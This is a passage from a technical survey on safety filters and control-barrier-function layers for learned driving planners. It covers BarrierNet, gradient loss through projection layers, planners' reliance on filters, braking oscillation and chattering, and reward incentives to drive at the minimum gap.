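where *u* is the executed acceleration. This is the forward pass. With only one action to choose, the solution is the proposal or the limit, whichever is lower. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a car travelling at 18 m/s. The required gap is 36 m, so *h* is 4 m. With *p* at 1 the limit is 1.1 m/s², and with *p* at 0.5 it is zero. A proposal of 0.5 m/s² therefore passes unchanged in the first case, and in the second the layer reduces it to zero.

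In the backward pass, training needs the derivative of *u* with respect to each of the layer's inputs. The program differentiates the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations that hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem, which requires solving one system of linear equations. In the example, the derivatives are simple enough to read off:

| | Effect of the proposal, ∂*u*/∂*f* | Effect of the coefficient, ∂*u*/∂*p* |
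|---|---|---|
| Proposal below the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Proposal above the limit | 0 | *h*/1.8 |

While the layer is intervening, the error in the executed action changes the coefficient *p* but not the proposal. BarrierNet learns by imitating a reference controller. If that controller accelerates harder than the layer allows, training raises *p* and the layer acts later, and if it brakes earlier than the layer requires, training lowers *p*.

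BarrierNet can learn how to approach the edge of the safety envelope, but engineers set the edge itself. Training cannot change the 1.8-second rule, the model of how the car moves or the limits on its acceleration. The coefficient *p* also drops out of the constraint when *h* is zero, so in the example above, a car that has closed to 36 m must brake at 1.1 m/s² or more, whatever value of *p* the network outputs.

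Xiao and colleagues compared ten networks trained with the BarrierNet layer to ordinary networks. The cars had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. When the training examples came from a controller that kept a margin above this limit, all ten networks with the layer obeyed it. When the examples came from an optimal controller that drove exactly at the limit, their time gap sometimes dipped slightly below 1.8 seconds. Some of the ordinary networks broke the rule in both settings. BarrierNet computed each action in under 0.01 seconds, while the optimal controller took 30 seconds.

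The BarrierNet paper also describes a simulated robot trained to avoid an obstacle with a radius of 6 m. When the obstacle was enlarged without further training, the robot with BarrierNet still avoided it, while a robot with an ordinary network followed its old path into it. A robot using a network with fixed barrier functions also avoided the obstacle but took an unnecessarily wide route.

### Driving from a camera image

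A car that steers by camera has no exact measurement of the gap ahead. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, had a single network produce everything the layer needs from the images of a front camera:

- a proposed acceleration and steering rate, which come from the network's estimates of speed and steering angle;
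- the car's offset from the lane centre and its heading relative to the road;
- the distance along the road to the obstacle, Δ*s*, and the obstacle's offset from the lane centre;
- the coefficients of the barrier functions.

The barrier function for an obstacle covers it with a disk of radius *r*:

$$h=\Delta s^2+(d-d_{\text{obs}})^2-r^2$$

Here *d* and $d_{\text{obs}}$ are the offsets of the car and the obstacle. This function contains only positions, so neither acceleration nor steering rate appears in its first derivative. The layer therefore applies the barrier condition repeatedly, first to *h* and then to $dh/dt+p_1h$, until the car's controls appear. Each step has its own trainable coefficient. Two other barrier functions keep the car within a set distance of the lane centre.

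The network learned to imitate a controller that had access to the true positions. The researchers started with about two hours of recorded driving and expanded it to around 400,000 images with VISTA, a simulator that renders new views from real recordings. The loss covered both the final actions and the intermediate estimates, including the speed and steering angle behind the proposal.

In VISTA, 53% of test runs ended in a crash without the safety layer and 28% with it. When the layer received the true positions instead of the camera estimates, the crash rate was 3%, so most of the remaining crashes came from perception errors. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position did the most harm, because they can put the obstacle on the wrong side of the car. The average smallest clearance rose from 0.43 m without the layer to 0.55 m with it, and to 0.61 m with true positions.

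The researchers also drove a full-size Lexus on a snowy test track, mostly around virtual obstacles and in a few runs around parked cars. The car left more room with the layer than without it, and in one example it avoided a car that it failed to avoid without the layer. The researchers compared individual paths and reported no crash rates, so the road tests show that the system can run in a real car but give little evidence of how often it fails.

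A later VISTA experiment, in *ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and Rus, 2024), revealed a different problem. It counted both crashes and how often the car got past the obstacle.

| Model | Crashed | Passed the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 6% | 94% |
| Fixed barrier functions | 4% | 39% |
| One BarrierNet | 3% | 33% |
| ABNet, ten layers combined | 0% | 100% |

The planner with one BarrierNet learned to brake hard and stop in front of the obstacle instead of steering around it. Judged by crash rate alone, it would look better than the planner with no layer. ABNet takes a weighted average of the actions from ten BarrierNet layers. Each action satisfies a linear constraint of the same form, so the average also satisfies a constraint of that form, and the safety proof still applies. The two VISTA experiments used different baseline networks, so their crash rates are not comparable.

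### What the guarantee requires

Xiao and colleagues prove that a car with BarrierNet stays inside the envelope, but their simulated cars crashed. The proof assumes that the car starts inside the envelope, that the layer receives the true state, that the vehicle moves exactly as the model predicts, and that the optimisation problem always has a solution.

The last assumption can fail even in the car-following example. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is exactly 36 m behind a stationary vehicle. The constraint requires braking at 20/1.8, or 11.1 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. A car limited to 8 m/s² could still stop within 25 m and avoid a collision, but the layer would have no action that satisfies both the constraint and the braking limit. For such a car, the 1.8-second rule does not give a true control barrier function for all traffic. The problem hardly arises in the merging example,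 where the cars travel at similar speeds. Xiao and colleagues avoid this conflict during training by removing the acceleration limits and using only examples that satisfy both conditions. They restore the limits afterwards and acknowledge that an unfamiliar situation may still have no solution.

The proof also treats time as continuous, while a real controller checks the constraint at intervals. If *p* is 20 per second and *h* is 1 m, the constraint lets *h* fall at 20 m/s. With checks every 0.1 seconds, *h* could fall by 2 m between checks, putting the car 1 m outside the envelope. Training chooses *p*, so training alone can cause this problem. Xiao, Wang and Rus attribute the single BarrierNet's crashes to badly learned coefficients of this kind. Once *h* is negative, the barrier condition requires it to rise again, but in the queue example that takes braking harder than the assumed 4 m/s².

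An error in the vehicle model has a similar effect. If ice halves the available braking to 2 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs 25 m to stop, and a layer that assumes 12.5 m will start braking too late. *Beyond Planning* (2026) points out that conventional controllers assume a known vehicle model and a smooth, feasible trajectory, and that an end-to-end planner provides neither. Its method, DIVA, has no safety layer, but it trains a driving network through a differentiable model of how the vehicle responds to its controls, so training can account for the difference between the planned path and the path the car takes. The benefit depends on how closely the model matches the car.

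### In the policy or in the environment

BarrierNet is trained to imitate a controller, so the controller's action always serves as the correct answer. Reinforcement learning has no such answer, and engineers can treat the same layer as part of either the environment or the policy. If the layer is part of the environment, the value function takes the proposed action as input and learns the layer's effects from experience. If it is part of the policy, the value function takes the executed action, and gradients pass through the layer during training.

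Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both arrangements. Both follow the same sequence from state to proposal to executed action to next state and reward, and they differ only in which of these steps count as part of the policy. The proof requires every safe action to result from at least one proposal, which projection ensures because it leaves safe proposals unchanged. The proof also assumes that the set of safe actions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two safe actions is safe. Driving often breaks this assumption. A car can pass a pedestrian in the road safely on the left or on the right, but not by steering halfway between. A designer then has to choose one side before applying the projection.

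Although the best value is the same, training may not reach it in both arrangements. For an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action in each state, the two gradients are

$$\text{environment:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{policy:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi(s)\,\nabla_a\varphi(s,a)\,\nabla_{\bar a}Q(s,\bar a)\big]$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, *a* is the proposed action and $\bar a=\varphi(s,a)$ is the executed one. The extra factor in the second line is the derivative of the layer.

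### Where the gradient disappears

When the safety layer is inside the policy, action aliasing can remove the gradient the planner needs to improve. Suppose the largest safe acceleration is 2 m/s² and the planner proposes 3 m/s². The layer returns 2, as it would for proposals of 2.9 or 3.1, so its derivative is zero. If the best acceleration in this state were 1 m/s², the value function's gradient would correctly favor a lower acceleration, but backpropagation would multiply that gradient by zero and the proposal would stay at 3.

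With two actions, part of the gradient survives. Let the first action again have a limit of 2, let the second be free, and let the value of the executed actions be

$$Q=-(\bar a_1-1)^2-(\bar a_2-3)^2$$

The best choice is (1, 3), which is safe. If the planner proposes (3, 1), the layer executes (2, 1). There the gradient of *Q* is (−2, 4), so both actions should change. The derivative of the layer is a matrix, and the calculation becomes

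$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-2\\4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

Training improves the second action, which runs along the edge of the envelope, but cannot change the first, which points back into the envelope. The proposal moves to (3, 3), and the car executes (2, 3), which has a value of −1 instead of the best possible value of 0. If both actions were beyond a limit, the whole gradient would be zero. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that projection can leave training "stuck indefinitely" for this reason.

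When the safety layer is part of the environment, errors in the estimated value can leave a nonzero gradient, as in the earlier quadrotor example. When the layer is part of the policy, training computes the layer's zero gradient exactly, so the planner always lacks that learning signal.

A penalty on the correction restores it. For a layer in the environment, engineers can subtract the penalty from the reward, as Wang did. For a layer in the policy, changing the reward is not enough, because the reward's gradient would still pass through the layer. Engineers instead add a weight *w* times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions directly to the training loss. In the one-dimensional example, this loss is $w(3-2)^2$ and its slope is 2*w*, so training moves the proposal from 3 down towards 2.

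The push weakens as the proposal nears the edge of the safe set and vanishes there, so this loss can bring the proposal to the edge but no further. In the two-dimensional example, the proposal stops at (2, 3), short of (1, 3), unless updates for other states happen to carry it across the edge. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a *penalty critic*, a second value network that estimates all the future penalties that follow a proposal. EGPO's intervention critic serves a similar purpose for takeovers. In Markgraf and colleagues' illustration, the penalty critic moved the proposal into the interior of the safe set.

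Engineers can also replace the projection. The 2025 paper on analytic gradients compares it with a "ray mask", which pulls actions towards a point inside the safe set. Suppose that proposals can go up to 6 m/s², the safe limit is 2 m/s² and the mask pulls towards a centre of −2 m/s². A layer that halves each proposal's distance above the centre turns 3 into 0.5. Its derivative is 0.5, so the planner still gets a training signal. However, the layer also changes safe proposals, such as turning 2 into 0.

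### Results on four control tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared the arrangements on four non-driving tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point-like robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. For policies with a single action per state, they used TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, with seven training runs per setting. They tried four penalty strengths, and the table shows results for the one with the highest average return, with the average number of interventions per episode in brackets.

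| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.01) | −13.2 (0.03) | −10.5 (4.1) | −8.1 (1.3) | −7.5 (16.5) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.3 (200) | −49.3 (193) | −44.3 (135) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −51.3 (82) | −26.1 (44) | −31.0 (43) |
| Building energy | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −26.5 (23) | −13.6 (16) | −12.6 (12) |

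Without a remedy for aliasing, placing the layer in the policy gave clearly worse returns on three of the four tasks, and several training runs failed to converge. With a remedy, it did at least as well as the penalised environment on every task, once Markgraf and colleagues allowed for random variation. The penalty critic did better where the best action usually lay well inside the envelope, while the distance loss did better in the navigation task, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles and the best safe action is usually on the envelope's edge. Making progress in dense traffic is probably more like the navigation task.

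The planner with the highest return often did not have the fewest interventions. On the pendulum task, the penalty critic earned the highest return but triggered the most corrections. On the building task, a stronger environment penalty eliminated interventions, but the return fell to about −21 or lower.

For A2C, whose policy draws its actions at random, the two arrangements gave identical results, as expected from the proof described earlier. A penalty raised the pendulum return from −177 to −25 at the best strength, but only to −156 at the highest. In the navigation task, a penalty with a strength of 1 or more raised interventions from 57 to 100 per episode and lowered the return from −19 to −50 or below. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task to the difficulty of weighing safety against performance.

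Differentiating through the layer also made training take about 4 to 12 times as long as it did with the layer in the environment. For large systems, it can require a prohibitive amount of memory. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, trained controllers for up to 100 simulated quadcopters through barrier-function layers. For the largest task, the standard method needed 33 GB of main memory, and it failed on the graphics card because it exceeded the 16 GB available. Their own method, which replaces a computationally demanding matrix inverse with a simple approximation, needed 1.6 GB of main memory and 2 GB on the graphics card. A layer that controls one car solves a far smaller problem, so memory is unlikely to limit its use in driving.

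### Reliance after joint training

*Safety Filtering While Training* considers a planner's reliance on its safety filter harmless as long as the filter stays on, and engineers never intend to run a jointly trained planner without its filter. *FAITH* also found that when the planner was not trained through the filter, its return fell because it had not adapted to the corrections, and safety fell slightly too.

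But the shared perception errors described earlier are especially serious in the camera-based system, because one network supplies both the proposal and the measurements the layer uses to check it. When those measurements miss an obstacle, whether the car avoids it depends on the quality of the proposal.

Joint training does little to improve that proposal by itself, because the loss depends on the executed action. While the layer is intervening, the part of the gradient that would bring the proposal back inside the envelope is zero. Consistent with this, Li, Kan and colleagues' trained controllers still proposed actions that the layer had to correct near obstacles. Xiao and colleagues observed the same in their driving system and suggest better proposals and coefficients to fix it. These results show that the layer remains in use, but not how badly the network would drive without it, because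 neither comes from a test with the layer removed and a correction near an obstacle may be small.

A planner trained with a safety filter can fail badly when the filter is removed. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tested this in simulation with three robots and four obstacles. Without its filter, a planner trained with Soft Actor-Critic collided in 98.3% of episodes, which the paper attributes to action aliasing. When the planner was also trained to imitate a controller's filter-corrected actions, it had no collisions in the same test. With 16 robots, a number it had never trained with, it still collided in 2% to 13% of episodes, depending on the version.

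The remedy works because it trains the proposal directly, without passing the training signal through the layer. The camera-based driving system does something similar. Its proposal comes from estimates of speed and steering angle, and its loss compares these estimates with the expert's values. Xiao, Wang and Rus suggest adding a loss on the proposed action to improve training. A driving network trained this way may depend less on its layer than one trained only on the executed action, but neither driving paper reports removing the layer to measure the difference.

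## Hard braking and oscillation at the edge of the envelope

An override layer can keep a car safe and still make it unpleasant to ride in. If the planner keeps driving the car toward the edge of the safety envelope, the layer has to keep intervening, so the car brakes hard, drops back, speeds up and brakes hard again.

### The cycle, second by second

Suppose a car follows another that drives at a steady 20 m/s. The following car's planner learned to follow at about 30 m without an override layer, so it proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² whenever the gap is larger. The layer uses the RSS distance from the earlier worked case, which is 40.4 m at 20 m/s and grows with the following car's speed. It checks the gap once a second. If the gap is too short, the layer brakes at 4 m/s² until the next check, without using the response time that RSS allows.

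| Time | Speed | Gap | Required gap | Until the next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 22 m/s | 49.0 m | 52.4 m | Layer brakes |
| 1 s | 18 m/s | 49.0 m | 29.4 m | Planner accelerates |
| 2 s | 19 m/s | 50.5 m | 34.8 m | Planner accelerates |
| 3 s | 20 m/s | 51.0 m | 40.4 m | Planner accelerates |
| 4 s | 21 m/s | 50.5 m | 46.3 m | Planner accelerates |
| 5 s | 22 m/s | 49.0 m | 52.4 m | Layer brakes |

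One second of braking lowers the required gap by 23 m, so the layer releases the brake. The car is now slower than the one ahead, so the gap grows for two seconds while the planner accelerates. Then the car becomes faster than the one ahead and the gap shrinks. After five seconds, the speed and gap are back to their starting values and the cycle repeats, so the car brakes hard twelve times a minute.

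The planner repeats this because its input does not include the intervention. One second after the layer brakes, the planner receives a speed of 18 m/s and a gap of 49 m. In training, the right response to that situation was to accelerate.

Training with the layer switched on does not necessarily end the cycle. The car in the table averages 20 m/s, the same as a car that holds a steady 20 m/s at a gap of 41 m and never triggers the layer. If the reward measures only progress, both cars get the same score, so training does not favor steady driving.

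Oscillation can also happen from side to side. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) mentions lane-keeping assistants that reduce lane departures but make the car bounce between the lane markings, so some drivers switch them off.

### Jerk and chattering

*Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³, and passengers feel it as a jolt. When the layer in the example takes over, the acceleration changes from +1 to −4 m/s². If the braking force takes 0.2 seconds to build up, the jerk is 25 m/s³. At the limit of 3.5 m/s³ assumed in DriveIRL's safety filter, the same change would take 1.4 seconds.

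*Chattering* is rapid switching between the planner's action and the layer's correction near the edge of the envelope. Checking more often makes the swings in speed smaller but the switching faster. However often it checks, the layer must brake for a fifth of the time to cancel the planner's acceleration, because in the long run the car has to match the speed of the one ahead. With ten checks a second, the speed varies by only 0.4 m/s, but the brakes come on twice a second.

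Chattering can also weaken the filter's safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that the guarantee depends on a model of how the vehicle responds to its controls. Engineers fit that model to test data, and if the data contain no rapid switching, the model may be wrong during chattering.

A threshold rule contributes to the problem because it brakes with the same force whether the gap is 3 cm or 3 m too short. Delay makes the swings in speed larger. Suppose each decision in the example takes effect one second late. The planner then accelerates for a second after the gap has become too short, and the layer brakes for a second after the gap is safe again. The car settles into a ten-second cycle between 24 and 16 m/s, twice the original swing, with two seconds of hard braking in each cycle.

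A layer can allow for delay by assuming the worst about what has happened since its last measurement, but this can itself make the layer switch on and off repeatedly. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, tested such a layer in the CARLA simulator, with a reckless driving program approaching a junction as another car arrived. Without delay, the layer braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it braked earlier and for longer in total, and switched on and off several times in one approach. Each new measurement tended to show that the other car had not done the worst, so the layer released the brake, then had to assume the worst again. The layer prevented a collision in every scenario they tested.

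Sensor noise can trigger the layer even when the planner drives steadily. If a car holds 20 m/s at a gap of 41 m, just over the required 40.4 m, and the distance measurement has a standard deviation of 1 m, about one reading in four falls below the limit. Underestimating the front car's speed by 0.5 m/s raises the required gap by about 1.2 m. A buffer before the limit avoids many of these false alarms, and software can also limit their effect. *Perception Simplex* (2022) describes a simulated car passing an obstacle in the next lane. The safety layer caused some extra braking, but the override algorithm kept brief false detections from slowing the car much.

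### A filter that looks further ahead

An ordinary projection filter makes the smallest possible correction to the present action, even if that leads to a larger correction a moment later. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that this causes chattering even when the filter has a very accurate model of the machine. Their filter instead predicts what the controller will propose over the next *M* steps and minimises the weighted sum of all the corrections:

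$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j\,\lVert \pi(x_j)-u_j\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi(x_j)$ is the controller's predicted proposal at step *j*, $u_j$ is the safe action, and the weight $w_j$ shrinks by 15% with each step. If the controller is heading for the limit, the filter starts correcting it early and gently.

In one test, a small quadrotor using the filter tried to fly 1.5 m to each side, although the position limit was 0.75 m. When the filter looked ten steps ahead (*M* = 10), the average oscillation near the limit fell from 16.3 to 3.6 cm and the largest correction fell by about a third, but the number of corrections rose from 76 to 194 in 497 time steps. In simulation, looking ten steps ahead increased computing time by about 60%. The filter also has to run a copy of the controller in its predictions, so it is no longer independent of the controller's software.

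### Training the planner to avoid corrections

The same three researchers then changed the training instead of the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* tests three changes, separately and together:

- the filter corrects every action during training;
- the reward falls by α times the squared size of each correction;
- every training episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe trajectory.

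For the last change, the program draws random starting states until the filter finds a safe trajectory from one. This noticeably sped up learning. The correction penalty made the flight smoother, and combining all three changes gave the highest return.

The main test used PPO to train a simulated quadrotor to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its position limits, so it could not follow the path perfectly and stay within them. The maximum return was 250. For comparison, other planners trained without the filter and lost β from their reward at every step that broke a limit. The table gives averages over five training runs. The input change measures how quickly the motor commands varied, so lower values mean smoother flight.

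| Training | Return, filter on | Input change, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200 | 16.4 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 208 | 10.0 | 229 | 78% |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210 | 4.7 | 222 | 67% |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199 | 3.2 | 207 | 75% |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 213 | 9.4 | 11 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214 | 7.5 | 31 | 0.22% |
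| All three changes, α = 10 | 211 | 3.8 | 211 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 202 | 3.0 | 202 | 0.22% |

A stronger penalty made the flight smoother in both groups. Raising α from 1 to 100 cut the input change by 60% and the return by about 5%. The returns have standard deviations of around 15, so differences of a few points mean little.

The planner trained without the filter and with β at 1 was almost as smooth as the smoothest filtered one, at 3.2 compared with 3.0. Smooth behaviour therefore does not require training with the filter, because a penalty for breaking the limits also teaches the planner to stay away from them. The filter's clearest benefit was almost eliminating violations during training, which matters most on a real vehicle, but it made each training step take about five times as long.

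The "filter off" column shows how the planner performed after the filter was removed. With α at 0.1 or 1, the planner flew well with the filter and very badly without it. With α at 10, the average return was the same in both conditions, although the planner still broke the limits when the filter was off. A penalty strong enough to improve the return can still leave the planner almost completely reliant on the filter.

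Flights with a real quadrotor gave a similar result. The planner trained without the filter and with β at 1 had the lowest input change, 144, compared with 154 to 235 for the three filtered planners. Its return of 312 was within their range of 306 to 316.

### A safeguard that predicts what the planner will do

Many hard brakes are unnecessary because the planner was about to slow down anyway. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a layer that estimates whether intervention is needed before it acts. The layer simulates the next nine seconds many times, first with the planner in control and then with alternatives such as hard braking. Each 0.75-second step without a collision earns 5 points, and later steps count for less. The layer intervenes only if the gap is below the RSS distance and an alternative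 scores at least 1 point more than the planner. That margin is about 2% of the highest possible score, which is about 46.

They compared the safeguard with a threshold rule like the one in the example, which braked at 4 m/s² whenever the gap was below the RSS distance. They tested each over about 7,200 km of simulated motorway traffic with unusually aggressive drivers, and counted braking of 2.3 m/s² or more as hard.

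| Result | RSS threshold rule | Adaptive safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hard brakes | 666 | 420 |
| Hard brakes per 1,000 km | 92.6 | 58.3 |
| Collisions | 61 | 54 |
| Average speed | 56.2 km/h | 59.3 km/h |

The rate of hard braking fell by 37%. The difference of seven collisions is small enough to be chance, but the collision rate did not rise noticeably. When the safeguard could also change lanes, it braked hard 28 times, compared with 687 for a worst-case rule that could also change lanes.

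The driving policy in these tests was a fixed car-following formula, so the tests do not show how a learned planner would adapt to the safeguard. They also favoured the safeguard, because the safeguard predicted other drivers' behaviour with the same kind of driver model that generated the traffic. Its predictions would probably be worse on a real road.

The safeguard is also harder to check than RSS. An engineer can check the RSS rule with a short calculation, but the safeguard's decision depends on 1,200 simulated futures at every step. Because the safeguard does not always brake when the gap is below the RSS distance, the RSS proof no longer applies to the car.

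### Gradual braking under RSS

A layer can keep a formal guarantee and still brake gently if it starts earlier. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, adapt RSS to assist human drivers. They observe that abrupt braking is dangerous in itself, because the car behind may not stop in time. In their version, braking builds up at a fixed jerk *j* until it reaches $a_{\min,\mathrm{brake}}$ and then stays constant. If the rear car starts at speed $v_r$ with no acceleration, the build-up takes $T=a_{\min,\mathrm{brake}}/j$, provided that the car does not stop sooner, and the safe distance is

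$$d_{\min}=\Big[v_rT-\tfrac16 jT^3+\frac{(v_r-\tfrac12 jT^2)^2}{2a_{\min,\mathrm{brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\mathrm{brake}}}\Big]_+$$

The table applies this to two cars at 20 m/s, using the braking values from the earlier worked example. The system starts to brake as soon as the distance becomes unsafe, so there is no separate response time.

| Jerk | Time to reach full braking | Safe distance |
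|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 s | 25.0 m |
| 4 m/s³ | 1 s | 34.8 m |
| 2 m/s³ | 2 s | 44.3 m |
| 1 m/s³ | 4 s | 62.3 m |

When braking builds up at 2 m/s³, the car loses only 0.25 m/s in the first half second. If the car ahead has kept its speed, the distance is usually safe again by then and the braking stops. The planner may close the gap again, but passengers feel a series of slight slowdowns instead of jolts.

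The RSS proof still holds because it works for any braking profile, as long as the layer calculates the safe distance for that profile, but gentler braking requires a longer gap. Automatic emergency braking must almost never react to an object that isn't there, so engineers tune the sensors knowing that the system will miss some real ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a false alarm does much less harm when the braking is gradual, so a system can react to weaker evidence and miss fewer real vehicles. They give no experimental results for the design.

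### Barriers and blending

A safety layer also acts before the limit if it uses a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the car may use up its remaining margin. The racing-simulator study by Oh and colleagues compared such a filter with one that took over completely at the last possible moment. Both used the same learned estimate of safety, and 29 people drove with each.

The barrier-based filter intervened for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305). Average jerk was also significantly lower. The two groups of drivers did not differ significantly in how often they crashed or left the track. Part of the smoothness came from the drivers, because the filter stays close to their input and people can turn a wheel or press a pedal only so fast. A neural network planner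 might benefit less because its proposals can jump from one step to the next.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, remove the switch altogether. Their method, AutoSafe, executes a weighted average of the planner's proposal *a* and a safe action $a_{\text{safe}}$:

$$\bar a=(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

The blending weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. In the car-following example, the proposal is +1 m/s² and the safe action is −4 m/s², so the two cancel when λ is 0.2. The car can settle at the gap where λ has this value and hold a steady speed, with a fifth of the full braking force applied continuously. The threshold rule instead brakes at full force for a fifth of the time.

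Blending also keeps part of the training signal that complete replacement removes, because a change in the proposal still changes the executed action, scaled by 1 − λ. However, the layer alters many safe proposals, and a blend of two safe actions can be unsafe. Cao, Zhao and colleagues allow hard safety checks alongside the blending. They tested AutoSafe on simulated control tasks and on a real cart that balances a pole, but not on cars.

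### Asking the planner for another proposal

The layers described so far correct the planner without giving it the reason. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the layer sends the planner the constraint it has broken, such as the position of an obstacle it missed. The planner then makes a new proposal, which the car follows if it passes the safety check. Otherwise, the layer brakes the car to a stop. The safety proof still holds because the layer checks the new proposal too.

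In the nuPlan simulator, the car faced a stationary obstacle in its lane that its perception had missed, and it completed 29 of 39 runs without an emergency stop. The link helped when the planner began to change lane before the car reached the zone where the layer had to brake. Bansal and colleagues report no nuPlan runs with the link switched off, so the number of stops the link prevented is unknown. A test in CARLA used an end-to-end driving network that cannot accept constraints. The layer prevented every collision in that test, but the car stopped in all ten runs.

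In another CARLA test, the safety layer used the driving network's lane detection to judge whether an obstacle was in the car's path. For obstacles in the next lane, it released the accelerator instead of braking. The car completed seven of ten runs when the layer had lane information and one of ten when it didn't, with no collisions in either case.

This second link makes the layer less independent. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Suppose also that the lane error alone causes an accident with probability 0.2, the missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.9 if the layer does not react, and the lane error misleads the layer with probability 0.5. Bansal and colleagues' formulas then give an accident probability of 0.20 with a fully independent layer, 0.56 with the lane link and 0.92 with no layer. They describe the added risk as marginal, but its size depends on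 how likely a lane error is to mislead the layer.

It also depends on how often both detectors fail together. Bansal and colleagues count two functions as independent if neither uses the other's output. Two outputs computed from the same camera image meet this definition, but glare could make both wrong. Their guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away.

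### Adjusting the layer to the planner's confidence

A strict override layer intervenes early, which slows a competent planner down. Making the layer more permissive lets a poor planner reach the edge of the envelope, where corrections are abrupt. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, vary the strictness while the car drives, using a second neural network to measure how familiar the planner's sensor readings are. The car may use up 55% of its remaining margin in one step when the readings look familiar, but only 8% when they look completely unfamiliar.

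The tests used simulated small race cars on tracks with sharper corners than the planner had trained on. Half the tests reduced tyre grip without updating the filter, so its safety guarantee no longer applied. Each method drove 60 laps in each condition.

| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Always strict (8%) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
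| Always permissive (55%) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted to confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjusted filter was as safe as the strict one and about as fast as the permissive one on normal grip. Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary, and they did not measure jerk or oscillation.

The method depends on confidence being low where driving is dangerous, but the confidence network cannot detect poor grip. Its confidence score was low at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and poor grip happened to matter most there. On a familiar bend that had become icy, confidence could stay high and the filter would remain permissive. With normal grip, such a mistake would not break the safety guarantee, which holds for every setting between 8% and 55%. Once the filter's model of the car is wrong, though, the extra margin depends on a learned score computed from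 the planner's own sensor readings, so a fault in those readings can affect the planner and the filter's strictness at the same time.

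## Why planners drive at the smallest margin allowed

Many remedies for hard braking deal with a planner that keeps driving at the override layer's limit. Planners often do this because of their reward. If the reward rises as the gap to the car ahead shrinks, and only a fixed minimum stops the car from getting closer, then the minimum gap earns the most reward.

### The best gap under a fixed minimum

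Let *g* be the gap and *R*(*g*) the reward per time step for driving at that gap. The override layer allows only gaps of at least $g_{\min}$, so the planner's problem is

$$\max_g\;R(g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g\ge g_{\min}$$

If *R* falls with every extra metre of gap, no gap above the minimum is optimal, because the layer also allows a slightly shorter gap that gives a higher *R*.

A Lagrange multiplier, which EGPO uses to turn a limit on takeovers into a penalty, also measures how strongly the reward pulls the planner towards a limit. At the best gap, the multiplier λ satisfies

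$$R'(g)+\lambda=0,\qquad \lambda\,(g-g_{\min})=0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

where *R*′(*g*) is the change in reward per extra metre. The second condition means that either the gap is exactly at the minimum or λ is zero. Suppose the reward falls by 0.1 per metre and the minimum is 40.4 m, as in the RSS example. The planner drives at 40.4 m and λ is 0.1. If engineers lowered the minimum to 39.4 m, the planner would earn 0.1 more per step, so λ is the reward gained per metre of relaxation. When λ is zero, a slightly different minimum would not change the planner's gap.

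A reward for progress gives a planner only a weak incentive to follow closely, because a car following another has the same average speed at any steady gap. Closing the gap from 60 m to 40 m gives a one-time gain of 20 m, which saves one second at 20 m/s. But if the planner is rewarded only for progress, it has no incentive to keep a longer gap, so even a weak incentive can lead it to choose the shortest gap allowed. The gain is larger at junctions and merges, where a planner that accepts shorter gaps gets through sooner.

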